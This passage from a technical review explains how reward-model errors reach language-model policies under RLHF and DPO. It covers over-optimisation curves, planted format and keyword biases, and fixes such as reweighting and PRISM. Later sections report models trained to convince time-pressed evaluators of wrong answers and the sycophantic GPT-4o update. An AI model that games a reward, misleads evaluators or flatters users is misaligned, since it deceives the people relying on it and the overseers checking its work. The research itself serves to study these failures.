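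To test the method, Xia and colleagues took datasets of human comparisons, flipped 40 per cent of the labels at random to imitate a poor judge, and restored the true labels for a fifth of the pairs. In another test, a small language model labelled the pairs and a much larger one stood in for the human. The table gives win rates at a sampling temperature of 0.1. Each row has its own baseline, so comparisons between rows mean little.

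| Task and source of errors | DPO on the mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO on all the true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, random flips | 65.0 | 78.8 | 80.4 |
| Dialogue, random flips | 55.3 | 67.1 | 68.0 |
| Dialogue, a small model's errors | 72.3 | 79.1 | 83.7 |

The correction recovered about 90 per cent of the loss when the errors were random and about 60 per cent when a real model made them. The test with a real model's errors (third row) is closer to the problem the method is meant to solve, because random flips don't systematically favour any kind of response. Even in that test, though, the larger model that stood in for people also judged the final results.

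Xia and colleagues compared debiased DPO with DPO on the mixed labels and on the full set of true labels, but not with DPO on the human-labelled fifth alone. This makes it hard to tell how much the AI labels added. Some of the gain may come from giving the reliable labels more weight.

Another version does not need the Bradley-Terry model and compares fresh samples from the policy with the reference model's responses during training. It raised the win rate on dialogue from 57.2 to 60.3, compared with 64.8 when all the true labels were used. This version's weights become more extreme as the policy moves away from the responses that people labelled, so it clips them to a fixed range.

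### Scoring answers unlike the training pairs

Even with perfect labels, a reward model can be wrong about responses unlike those it was trained on. Kutalev and Markoff's preference model, for example, did little better than guessing on pairs of responses from a model whose outputs it had not been trained on. Training the policy creates a similar mismatch, because the policy's responses gradually stop resembling the SFT model's.

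*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) analyses this second case. Suppose readers prefer answers about bread that contain more chemistry, up to a point, and the SFT model's answers all fall short of that point. A reward model that can only add a fixed amount for each technical term will learn that more terms are better, and it will correctly rank nearly every pair of answers the SFT model writes. Optimisation then produces answers with far more terminology than readers want, and the reward model gives them higher and higher scores.

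More pairs from the SFT model would not help, because they would fit the same wrong rule. In general, a reward model that cannot represent human preferences exactly will make errors somewhere, and training makes it most accurate on the kinds of responses that are most common in the data. The best fit for the SFT model's responses is usually not the best fit for the current policy's. If the reward model could represent the preferences exactly, the problem would disappear with enough data.

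The obvious remedy is to have people label the current policy's responses, but Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old labels instead. They retrain the reward model with each original pair weighted by

w = [π(y_c|x) · π(y_r|x)] / [π_SFT(y_c|x) · π_SFT(y_r|x)]

If the current policy is three times as likely as the SFT model to write the chosen response and half as likely to write the rejected one, the pair's loss is multiplied by 1.5. The weighted loss then has the same expected value as the loss on new pairs from the current policy. Pairs that the policy would no longer write get little weight, so when the reward model cannot fit every pair, it fits the others more closely.

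These weights vary greatly for real text because each is a product over hundreds of tokens. Ackermann and colleagues therefore reduce this variation, in part by raising the weights to the power 0.001. That turns a weight of one million into 1.014, so the pairs count almost equally in their language experiments.

The full method did raise a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate on a summarisation task, from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6%, averaged over three runs. For a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model, the win rate rose from 66.1% to 69.5% in a single run. In both experiments, an existing reward model was used instead of people to label the training pairs and judge the results. When GPT-4.1 nano did both instead, the summarisation win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

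Much of this gain probably comes from another change the method makes after each round, which is to measure the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the SFT model. This lets the policy move further from the SFT model. In a separate run, ordinary PPO scored 59.6. Updating the KL reference while keeping the old reward model raised that to 67.5, and the full method reached 68.6 with two rounds and 71.7 with three. The evidence that reweighting repairs reward models is less convincing than the analysis of why they fail.

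Training the reward model on new samples without new judgements may not help either. Ackermann and colleagues also tested an earlier method that retrains the reward model on the current policy's own responses with synthetic labels. It scored 57.1 on the summarisation task, below ordinary PPO, although its results varied by about 10 points between runs.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found a different mismatch, between the reward model and the PPO training setup. The benchmark tests whether a reward model can pick the one correct response out of four. Scores on it correlated well (0.87) with how well 113 reward models chose the best of 16 responses from one SFT model. The researchers then used 17 reward models to train that SFT model with PPO. Most reward models with decent benchmark scores raised its average on a set of standard tests from 54.1 to around 60. But reward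 models did much worse if they had started from a different chat model, even when they scored near the top of the benchmark, or if their training prompts differed from the PPO prompts.

The reward models differed in their starting points and prompts, not in who wrote the responses they learned from. Those that failed under PPO could still pick good responses from among those the unchanged SFT model generated. A plausible explanation is that they became unreliable once the policy began changing in response to their scores, though the experiment did not establish the cause.

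Earlier reports also warned against relying on reward model benchmark scores. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) notes that a higher score does not necessarily lead to a better model after reinforcement learning. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between score and performance after reinforcement learning among the top reward models on the original RewardBench.

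The timing of the labels probably matters for self-generated pairs. If the SFT model writes all the pairs before training starts, the labeller only has to rank ordinary samples, which is close to the best-of-16 test, so a benchmark score should be a fair guide to choosing a labeller. If the labeller keeps scoring the policy's outputs as the policy changes, the benchmark score is a weaker guide, and a reward model built from the same SFT model is the safer choice.

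### When the better answers share an irrelevant trait

A preference pair doesn't record why the labeller chose one response, so a reward model can learn to reward an irrelevant trait that the better responses happen to share. Self-generated pairs are vulnerable to this error because the policy writes both responses, and any correlation between quality and style in its output carries over into the data.

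*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) tested this with a model that used the word "AI" in about half of its answers, whatever the topic, and gave better answers when it used the word. GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each prompt by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst formed a preference pair. A reward model trained on these pairs then selected answers by best-of-N. The table compares the share of selected answers that contained "AI" with the share expected if an answer with the word always beat one without it.

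| Samples per prompt | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured share | 45.4% | 65.0% | 81.6% | 93.6% | 97.2% |
| If the word always won | 45.4% | 70.2% | 91.1% | 99.2% | over 99.9% |

Hahm and colleagues call this effect "alignment tampering", although it does not require the model to detect that it is in training. Most of their other experiments used a version of the model that showed the link mainly on certain prompts and used the word in about 20 per cent of its answers overall. PPO and DPO both raised that share to 100 per cent. The answers also improved, so a developer tracking only the win rate would not notice the problem.

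The reward model's preference for the word did not come from its labeller, GPT-4.1. Given two answers that were similar apart from the word, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without it 79.4 per cent of the time. Its labels were reasonable judgements of quality, but the reward model trained on them preferred the answer with the word 76.9 per cent of the time.

The composition of the pairs explains the reversal. In 41.21 per cent of them, only the chosen answer contained the word, and in 0.12 per cent, only the rejected answer did. So when only one answer contained the word, it was the chosen one 99.7 per cent of the time. A reward model can lower its loss by scoring answers on whether they contain the word, which is much easier to detect than quality.

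Human labels showed the same pattern. Hahm and colleagues asked 20 people to pick the best and worst of four answers for 50 prompts each. In 36.05 per cent of the 993 usable results, only the best answer contained the word, and in 1.31 per cent only the worst one did. Debiased DPO would do little here because it corrects disagreements between people and the judge, and they mostly agreed on this point.

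The size of the effect depended on how strongly the word was linked to better answers. Best-of-16 raised the word's share from 11.0 to 33.2 per cent when answers with the word were only slightly better than the others, but did not raise it when the two kinds of answer were about equally good.

### A fair reward model and a linked policy

Replacing the reward model did not solve the problem. Hahm and colleagues tried four public reward models that had not been trained on the confounded pairs. In the matched comparisons, these models scored the answer with the word higher only 13 to 30 per cent of the time. Yet when they were used to select among the policy's own answers, the share of selected answers containing the word still rose with the number of samples. The policy's answers with the word were better in other ways, so they scored higher. This positive covariance between the word and reward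 came from what the policy wrote, and it made the word spread.

This limits what a developer can learn by auditing the reward model alone. A test with matched pairs shows whether a reward model favours a trait for its own sake, and all four of these reward models would pass it. To predict whether the trait will spread, the developer also has to measure the reward gap on the policy's actual responses.

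A reward model trained on confounded pairs can also affect a policy without the link. Hahm and colleagues used such reward models to train two ordinary models with PPO. At the point in training with the highest win rate, the word's share had risen from 10.0 to 21.4 per cent in Qwen3-4B and from 11.0 to 15.0 per cent in Llama-3.2-3B. It rose far more in the linked model, from about 20 to 100 per cent. If the evaluation used 500 prompts, as in the main experiments, Llama's 4-point rise is only about twice its standard error. The reward model's learned preference does seem to carry over to ordinary policies, but the effect is much stronger when the policy's own writing contains the link.

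Even a small share of confounded pairs can have an effect. When Hahm and colleagues mixed them into ordinary human comparisons, 5 per cent was enough for best-of-N to make the word more common.

The experiments show what happens once a policy has such a link, but they don't measure how often ordinary training produces one, because Hahm and colleagues created it deliberately. They say that its natural occurrence "remains an open question". The quality difference in their main experiments was also very large. One public reward model gave answers with the word an average score of −6 and answers without it an average of −37. An ordinary SFT model is unlikely to produce two groups of answers that differ so much in quality.

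But weaker links are quite plausible. A model may have learned its best and worst answers from different sources, each with its own traits. Hahm and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Fulay and colleagues in which reward models trained on truthfulness data showed a political bias, which suggests that accuracy and political leaning can be correlated in real data. Hahm and colleagues also found the same best-of-N effect with nine other deliberately created traits, including brand promotion and sexist claims, so the problem is not limited to a harmless keyword.

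### Trying to separate quality from the trait

Researchers have designed several kinds of reward model to ignore irrelevant features, and Hahm and colleagues tested three of them on the confounded pairs. The win rates compare the policy after PPO with the policy before it, so 50 per cent means no improvement.

| Reward model | How it tries to ignore irrelevant features | Highest share with the word | Win rate |
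|---|---|---|---|
| WARM | Averages the parameters of several reward models | 100% | over 90% |
| RRM | Adds pairs whose rejected response answers a different prompt | 67% | 70% |
| InfoRM | Discards information that does not help to predict the label | 59% | 64% |

WARM improved the answers but did not limit the trait. This is unsurprising, because averaging removes errors that differ between reward models, and all of these had learned from the same lopsided pairs. InfoRM has a similar problem, because the word does help predict the label. RRM's extra pairs partly break the link between the word and the label, since even a good answer with the word must lose when it answers the wrong question. But pairs with the word only in the chosen answer were still 2.5 times as common as pairs with it only in the rejected one. InfoRM and RRM slowed the trait's growth mainly by also slowing the policy's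 improvement. With best-of-N, the trait and the quality rose together under all three methods.

Hahm and colleagues also retrained the reward model over five rounds. In each round they sampled new answers from the best policy so far, had GPT-4.1 rank them, added the new pairs to the old ones, and trained a new reward model. They then restarted the policy from its original state. The word spread as quickly in the second and third rounds as in the first, more slowly in the fourth, and much less in the fifth. By then the win rate was also rising more slowly.

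Retraining worked so slowly because the new pairs diluted the evidence in favour of the word without adding any against it. By the fifth round, the share of pairs in which only the chosen answer had the word had fallen from 41.21 to 16.88 per cent, and the share in which only the rejected answer had it had fallen from 0.12 to 0.04 per cent. The policy used the word in nearly every answer, so most of the new pairs had it on both sides and carried no information about it.

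The method Hahm and colleagues propose for detecting the problem is not yet reliable. It samples 512 answers to a prompt and checks whether they form two clusters with different rewards. It flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the linked model and only 2 for an ordinary one, so it is a reasonable warning sign for a model as a whole. But only 44 per cent of the flagged prompts were ones where the link was supposed to appear.

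The dataset lacks pairs in which the good answer omits the word and the bad answer contains it, as well as pairs of equally good answers that differ only in the word. GPT-4.1's preference in the matched comparisons suggests that labels on the second kind would teach the reward model to give lower scores to answers containing the word. Hahm and colleagues did not try training on such pairs. A developer would have to suspect that the word was biasing the reward model before producing them. If the policy rarely writes a good answer without the word, a person or another model would also have to write or edit some of the responses, so the pairs would no longer be entirely self-generated.

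## Measurements of reward model errors reaching the policy

Researchers need to know the correct reward to measure how much of a reward model's error reaches the policy. Having people judge every checkpoint of every training run would cost too much, so most experiments use a substitute. Some use a large reward model in place of people and train a smaller one to imitate it. Others add a known bias to the training pairs and count how often the policy shows it.

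### Over-optimisation curves

The first design goes back to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used GPT-3-era models. A 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold model, stood in for human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses written by the policy, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised the policy against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score. Because the policy wrote the pairs itself, the design does not depend on copying another model's text.

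As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gold score's gain:

best-of-N: gain = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d · (a − b · log d)

The constant a sets how fast the score rises at first, and b sets how soon the rise turns into a fall. Under best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak comes at about best-of-1,400, and best-of-5 gets about 60 per cent of the maximum gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

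Larger proxies had a smaller b, so a policy could be optimised further against them before the gold score fell. More training comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A larger policy did not exploit the proxy any faster. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be sensitive to training settings.

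Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves, each extra proxy point brings on average this much extra gold score:

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

With equal variances, the gold score rises half a point for every point the proxy gains, so it lags behind the proxy but never falls. The gold score falls only if the reward model's errors get worse as responses become more unusual, for example if it keeps rewarding length well after extra length has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues attribute most of b to errors of this kind.

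DPO shows the same pattern, although it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers DPO and two related methods on models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold score. The win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted them with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length during training changed the win rate at a given distance from the reference model, but did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so length was evidently not the only error the policies were exploiting.

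### How much optimisation a set of labels can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean law for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In a simplified model where gold rewards are independent draws from a bell curve, they prove that

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward, K is the KL divergence from the starting policy, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all responses that are candidate answers to a given prompt.

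The part with K comes from the standard inequality that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive number t. This bound is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This accounts for the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves, where the gold score rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

The part with M comes from counting responses: M comparisons involve at most 2M, and in this model the labels carry no information about any others. The policy can therefore do no better than the best compared response that suits the prompt. On average, the best of n draws from a bell curve lies at most σ√(2 log n) above the mean. With p = 1, the limit is about 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000, an increase of only 37 per cent for 500 times as many labels.

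The bound implies that the gain levels off, not that it falls. Aouad and colleagues also show that if the proxy equals the expected gold reward given the labels, the average proxy and gold scores are equal under every policy, so optimising harder never lowers the average gold score. The gain can therefore fall only if the proxy scores some responses higher than the labels justify. A neural network can easily do this for responses unlike any in its training pairs.

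Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label pairs of responses from a 4-billion-parameter chat model, then trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the peak gold score under best-of-N closely followed the square root of log M (R² = 0.992). A curve in log M fitted almost as well (0.990), but curves in √M (0.803) and M (0.571) fitted much worse. The slow growth is therefore well supported, but its exact shape is less certain. The pattern also held when random noise flipped about a third of the labels.

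Aouad and colleagues used best-of-N sampling and also reweighted 8,192 sampled responses per prompt by an exponential of the reward, which approximates the optimal policy described in earlier sections. They did not train a policy, so their results leave out the side effects of changing a network's parameters.

A policy trained on a poor proxy reward can get worse quickly. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal-reasoning model with GRPO, a variant of PPO that compares several responses to the same prompt. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the model's proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while its accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50 to 33 per cent. On a larger set of 320 examples, 141 answers went from right to wrong over the full run and only 4 from wrong to right. The responses grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. Any kind of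 proxy can fail like this, so the case is a warning about proxies in general more than about reward models trained on preferences.

Other recent work tries to control or predict the gap. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) uses the economists' term "rent" for proxy reward that gold reward does not support, and reports that frequent checks by a gold model during training reduce it. Developers outside the laboratory have no gold model, so they would need to use people or some other trusted test for these checks. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) uses an edited reward model's scores to forecast how far and in which direction the policy's behaviour will move. This puts the covariance rule into practice and could let a developer compare possible repairs before training.

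### Length and format

Gold-model experiments show that errors matter but not which errors the policy learns. Length was the first error researchers measured in detail. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) studied reinforcement learning in three settings and found that longer responses accounted for most of the rise in reward. Training policies with a reward that depended only on length reproduced most of the improvement over the SFT model that a learned reward had brought. This casts doubt on the evaluation as well as the reward model, because scores from a judge that favors extra length don't show whether anything else has improved.

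Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, planted a preference for bold text and lists in the labels and traced it through to the policy. They took pairs from UltraFeedback and removed every example that contained either format. Then they added a few pairs in which the chosen response had the format and the rejected one was the same text without it. They tested the resulting reward models on 200 pairs per format that differed only in the format. An unbiased reward model would prefer the formatted version about half the time.

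| Share of added pairs | None | 0.14% | 0.35% | 0.70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers bold text | 57.5% | 61.0% | 66.0% | 88.0% |
| Prefers lists | 51.0% | 71.5% | 74.0% | 77.5% |

The original dataset had about 71,600 pairs, so 0.7 per cent is at most about 500. So few pairs could have such a large effect partly because Zhang and colleagues had removed every other example of bold text and lists, which left no counterexamples. In an ordinary dataset, where some bad answers also have lists, the same 500 pairs would probably have less effect.

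The policy experiments used a reward model trained with 0.7 per cent bold pairs and 1.4 per cent list pairs. It preferred bold text 83 per cent of the time and lists 80 per cent. The policy started as an 8-billion-parameter SFT model that rarely used bold text. One-round DPO followed the standard procedure, with five responses from the SFT model to each of 60,000 prompts. Three-round DPO used 20,000 prompts per round, with responses from the latest policy, so both versions made the same number of queries to the reward model.

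| Training | Responses with bold text | Responses with lists | Length-controlled win rate | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2 | 76.9 |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4 | 79.4 |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1 | 80.5 |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8 | 73.6 |

One round of DPO multiplied the odds of bold text by about 12, and three rounds by about 100. The odds of lists rose by factors of only 2.2 and 3.4. Bold text was much more common after PPO than after one round of DPO, but lists were only slightly more common.

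Sampling can explain the difference between one round and three. If the SFT model uses bold text in 0.37 per cent of its responses, only about 2 per cent of prompts get a bold response among five samples, so the reward model's bias toward bold can affect very few pairs. After the first round, Zhang and colleagues found about as much bias as after one-round DPO on all 60,000 prompts. If 4.2 per cent of responses then have bold text, about 19 per cent of prompts in the next round will get at least one bold response. Fresh samples therefore help the policy learn the reward model's errors for the same reason that they help it learn real preferences.

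The planted pairs caused only part of the increase. When Zhang and colleagues trained a finished chat model with one-round DPO, both formats became more common even with the reward model trained on no examples of either. That reward model still slightly favoured bold text, and it may also have favoured good answers that happened to use lists.

Much of the apparent improvement in win rates may come from presentation. Three-round DPO more than tripled the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, but the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, preferred the version with bold text in 89.5 per cent of Zhang and colleagues' matched pairs. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose by less than 4 points with DPO and fell with PPO.

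### Training a reward model to ignore shortcuts

A reward model that relies on length or lists has learned a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the labels in its training data but is not what people want. Deleting the examples that contain the feature can remove the shortcut, but it discards much of the data when the feature is common. Zhang and colleagues lost 57 per cent of their data when they removed every pair with bold text or lists. The resulting reward model had almost no bias towards either format, but its accuracy on difficult chat comparisons fell from 71.4 to 64.4 per cent.

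Zhang and colleagues did better with a reward model that produces two scores, one for quality and one for format. The ordinary loss trains the sum of the two scores to fit the labels. A second loss pushes the quality score's correlation with the number of formatted items towards zero and increases the format score's correlation with that number. After training, only the quality score serves as the reward. This cut the preference for bold text from 89.0 to 50.5 per cent and for lists from 92.5 to 53.0 per cent, and accuracy on the difficult chat comparisons rose slightly to 72.8 per cent. They used such a reward model to rank existing chat models, not to train a new one.

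Repairs that target one bias at a time can miss others or make them worse. Zhang and colleagues tested OffsetBias, a public reward model whose developers had used specially built data to remove several known biases from an earlier model. It still preferred bold text 77.5 per cent of the time, and its preference for lists rose from 68.5 per cent in the earlier model to 84.0 per cent.

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, try to handle several shortcuts at once with a method called PRISM. It measures features of every response, including its length, the variety of its vocabulary, and how much it flatters or agrees with the user (as rated by GPT-4o). The loss is

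L = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) − λ₁ · S) + λ₂ · C

S measures how similar the chosen and rejected responses are in these features, and C is the sum of the squared correlations between the reward and each feature. When two bread answers have the same length and tone, S is large, and the reward model has to separate them by a wider margin to reach the same loss. This pushes it to learn more from pairs where the shortcuts don't help. C discourages it from using the shortcuts on any pair. Because λ₁ never exceeds 0.1, the extra margin is small, and C may well account for much of the effect.

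On RM-Bench, a set of comparisons that vary content and style separately, an ordinary reward model's scores correlated strongly with length and somewhat with tone and sycophancy, while PRISM's correlations were close to zero. PRISM scored 71.0 per cent overall, against 70.1 for the next best model. On the benchmark's hard level, though, it scored 46.9 per cent, below both the 50 per cent expected from guessing and the best competitor's 53.0 per cent. Removing a correlation across the whole dataset evidently doesn't ensure good judgement when style and substance conflict.

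Zero correlation may not be the right target either, since good answers to complicated questions are often longer. Ye and colleagues also include helpfulness among the features they extract with GPT-4o, and it would be strange for preference training to aim for a reward model that doesn't correlate with helpfulness.

Ye and colleagues also tested the repaired reward model's effect on a policy. They had Gemma-2-9B-it generate response pairs, labelled the pairs with several reward models, and trained a policy with DPO on each labelled set. The policy trained on PRISM's labels had higher win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 than those trained on labels from an ordinary reward model and two earlier repairs, and its responses were moderate in length. This supports the method, within the usual limits of a language-model judge.

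### Pairs from the extremes of many samples

The usual recipe samples five responses and pairs the highest scorer with the lowest. A larger sample should improve the chosen response and increase its contrast with the rejected one, but it also gives the reward model more chances to pick a response it scores wrongly. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) increased the number of samples from 5 to 200 for four SFT models, using the reward model ArmoRM as the labeller. Win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 fluctuated or fell. With 400 samples, their version of this recipe gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a length-controlled win rate of 42.0%, compared with the 48.2% that Meng and colleagues reported with five.

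The pattern of results suggests that the choice of rejected responses causes this, although it looks like over-optimisation. For each prompt, Xiao and colleagues picked seven responses: those with the highest and lowest scores, and those closest to μ, μ ± σ and μ ± 2σ, where μ is the mean score and σ the standard deviation. They then trained a policy on each of the 21 possible pairs. The best rejected response was the one near μ − 2σ rather than the lowest-scoring one. Taking the chosen response from the top of the range worked well. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing μ + 2σ with μ − 2σ gave a win rate of 48.2, about 3 points more than pairing the two extremes. Pairing μ + 2σ with μ + σ gave only 34.6, probably because the responses were too alike.

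They choose the highest scorer among all n samples and reject the lowest of a random five. In a normal distribution, the lowest of five lies about 1.2σ below the mean on average, so this only roughly approximates μ − 2σ. Performance still generally improved as n rose from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200. With 400 samples, that model reached 49.1.

With the new choice of rejected response, performance mostly did not fall as n rose. It should have fallen if most of the highest-scoring responses exploited errors in the reward model, so selecting the best of 200 seems to have stayed short of the point where further optimisation against this reward model lowers response quality. The lowest-scoring of 200 responses may be so obviously bad that the policy can tell it from the highest-scoring one without learning anything about good writing. Xiao and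 colleagues report that pairing these two extremes gave the lowest training loss but not the best policy, and they suspect overfitting. They had no gold scores, so they could not check how many of the extreme responses the reward model had misjudged.

### When a better reward model makes little difference

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a more accurate reward model always produces a better policy, as it should if errors simply pass from one to the other. Larger reward models improved performance on mathematics by up to 5 per cent but brought only marginal gains in other areas. Better preference data mattered more, improving instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8 per cent. Tülu 3's similar scores with five different judges also suggest that greater accuracy does not always improve the policy.

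One possible reason for such a result is that the larger reward model shared the weaker one's worst errors. Training may also have stopped before the policy could exploit the weaker reward model, or the benchmarks may not have measured what had changed. Three rounds of training with Zhang and colleagues' reward model doubled the share of responses with lists, but a developer who looked only at GSM8K would have seen a modest improvement and no sign of a bias.

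Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical reason in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* Accuracy depends only on whether the reward model puts responses in the right order, while reinforcement learning also needs the scores to differ enough to provide a direction. Suppose a policy gives the starch answer with probability p = σ(z) and the dry-air answer otherwise, where z is the quantity that training adjusts. The slope of the expected reward with respect to z is

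p(1 − p) · (reward for starch − reward for dry air)

With p = 0.5, the slope is 0.0025 for a lead of 0.01 points and 0.25 for a lead of 1 point. The policy therefore learns a hundred times faster with the larger lead, although both reward models rank the answers correctly. Multiplying all the scores by 100 would fix this toy example, but not a reward model that separates the policy's responses well on some prompts and hardly at all on others.

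Razin and colleagues prove that when a reward model gives the policy's responses nearly equal scores, training can be extremely slow even if it ranks them all correctly. A less accurate reward model with more widely spread scores can produce a better policy in the same training time. The spread depends on what the policy writes, so the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another. Experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the theory.

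This argument applies mainly to methods such as PPO, which use the size of the reward. DPO on self-generated pairs uses only which response scored higher, so the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses should matter more for DPO, though the ranking is also more likely to be wrong when the two scores are very close.

These results do not show that reward errors are harmless. A slow optimiser also picks up errors slowly, and a policy that has changed little from the SFT model will look safe under almost any reward model.

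### When people make the error

In the gold-model experiments, the labels are correct by definition, so all the error arises between the labels and the proxy. Gao and colleagues point out that this setup omits any mismatch between the labels and what people want. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured that mismatch in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models on two tasks where the right answer was known: questions about long passages (QuALITY) and programming problems (APPS). People then had 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether each answer was correct.

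After training, the models were better at convincing these evaluators but no better at the tasks. The evaluators' false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accepted as right, rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY and 18.3 on APPS. Nobody had instructed the models to mislead anyone, but training rewarded answers that looked right, and a model can produce such answers without making them correct.

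A reward model that predicted these evaluators perfectly would still have given high scores to convincing wrong answers. Collecting more of the same labels would not fix that, and neither would debiased DPO, because it corrects an AI judge towards the human labels. A developer would have to improve the human judgements, for instance by giving evaluators more time, the key evidence from the source passage, or a program's results on a thorough set of tests. The evaluators in this experiment worked under time pressure, so the effect may differ in size for careful experts, but paid annotators who compare thousands of responses also work quickly.

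If a policy's output attributes stale bread to dry air, we can't tell from the output alone whether the labellers believed that explanation or the reward model overrated it.

### Tracing a habit in a finished model

Researchers sometimes trace a policy's habit back to the reward after the habit has appeared. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The over-optimised responses also produced a distinctive pattern in the policy's internal activations, and the paper proposes feeding such activations to the reward model so that it can adapt as the policy changes. The comparison shown covers only eight over-optimised and eight normal responses, but the researchers had the reward model and could check its scores directly.

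The cause is harder to establish in the best-known case from a deployed product. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said that the update had put too much weight on short-term feedback. A longer account, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), said that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also said that user ratings can favour more agreeable responses.

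According to the second account, the usual checks missed the problem. Offline evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no evaluation in OpenAI's release process specifically measured sycophancy. User approval was not an independent check, because the update had trained the model partly on user approval.

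The case resembles Wen and colleagues' experiments more than Gao and colleagues' curves. The new signal may have predicted users' ratings quite accurately while those ratings were a poor guide to what served the users. Users were rating ChatGPT's own responses, so the failure occurred even with preference data about the system's own behaviour.

A company's report of this kind can establish which signals the company changed, in what order, and which tests it ran, which outsiders have no other way to learn. It is weaker evidence about what caused the sycophancy. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested alone, and it called its explanation likely. It did not publish the reward gap between agreeing and disagreeing responses, or the result of retraining the model without the user ratings. With those two measurements, outsiders could work out how much of the sycophancy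 came from the user ratings and how much from the other changes.

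## What repeated rounds do when the judge is fixed, retrained or the model itself

Many recipes repeat a cycle in which the latest policy writes new responses, a labeller turns them into pairs, and the developer trains the policy on those pairs. Later rounds often help, as the two-round DPO results showed, but each one can also train more of the labeller's errors into the policy. How far the errors spread depends mostly on whether the labeller changes between rounds and on which model serves as the reference.

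### A fixed reward model

In the bread example with a 1-point overrating and β = 1, one round of optimisation multiplies the odds of the dry-air mistake by e, which raises its share from 20 to about 40 per cent. If the developer starts each new round from the latest policy, uses that policy as the reference model and keeps the same reward model, the odds rise by the same factor every round. The share reaches 65 per cent after the second round and 83 per cent after the third.

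The reward model is no worse in the third round than in the first. Each round multiplies the current policy's probabilities by exp(r/β), so after T rounds

π_T(y|x) ∝ π_SFT(y|x) · exp(T · r(x, y)/β)

T rounds at β give the same policy as a single round at β/T. Ten rounds at β = 1 are therefore equivalent to one round at β = 0.1, and they put the mistake in 99.98 per cent of answers. If the developer uses β = 0.1 in each round, overrating the mistake by a tenth of a point is enough to raise its share of answers to 40, 65 and then 83 per cent over three rounds.

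The KL penalty normally stops this because it grows with distance from the reference model. If the SFT model stays the reference, every round has the same optimum, and the share of dry-air answers stays at 40 per cent however often the developer repeats the training. If the latest policy becomes the reference, the penalty starts again from zero. In the example, the policy after three rounds lies at a KL divergence of 0.93 from the SFT model, but the penalty measured only the small steps within each round, which were 0.11, 0.12 and 0.08.

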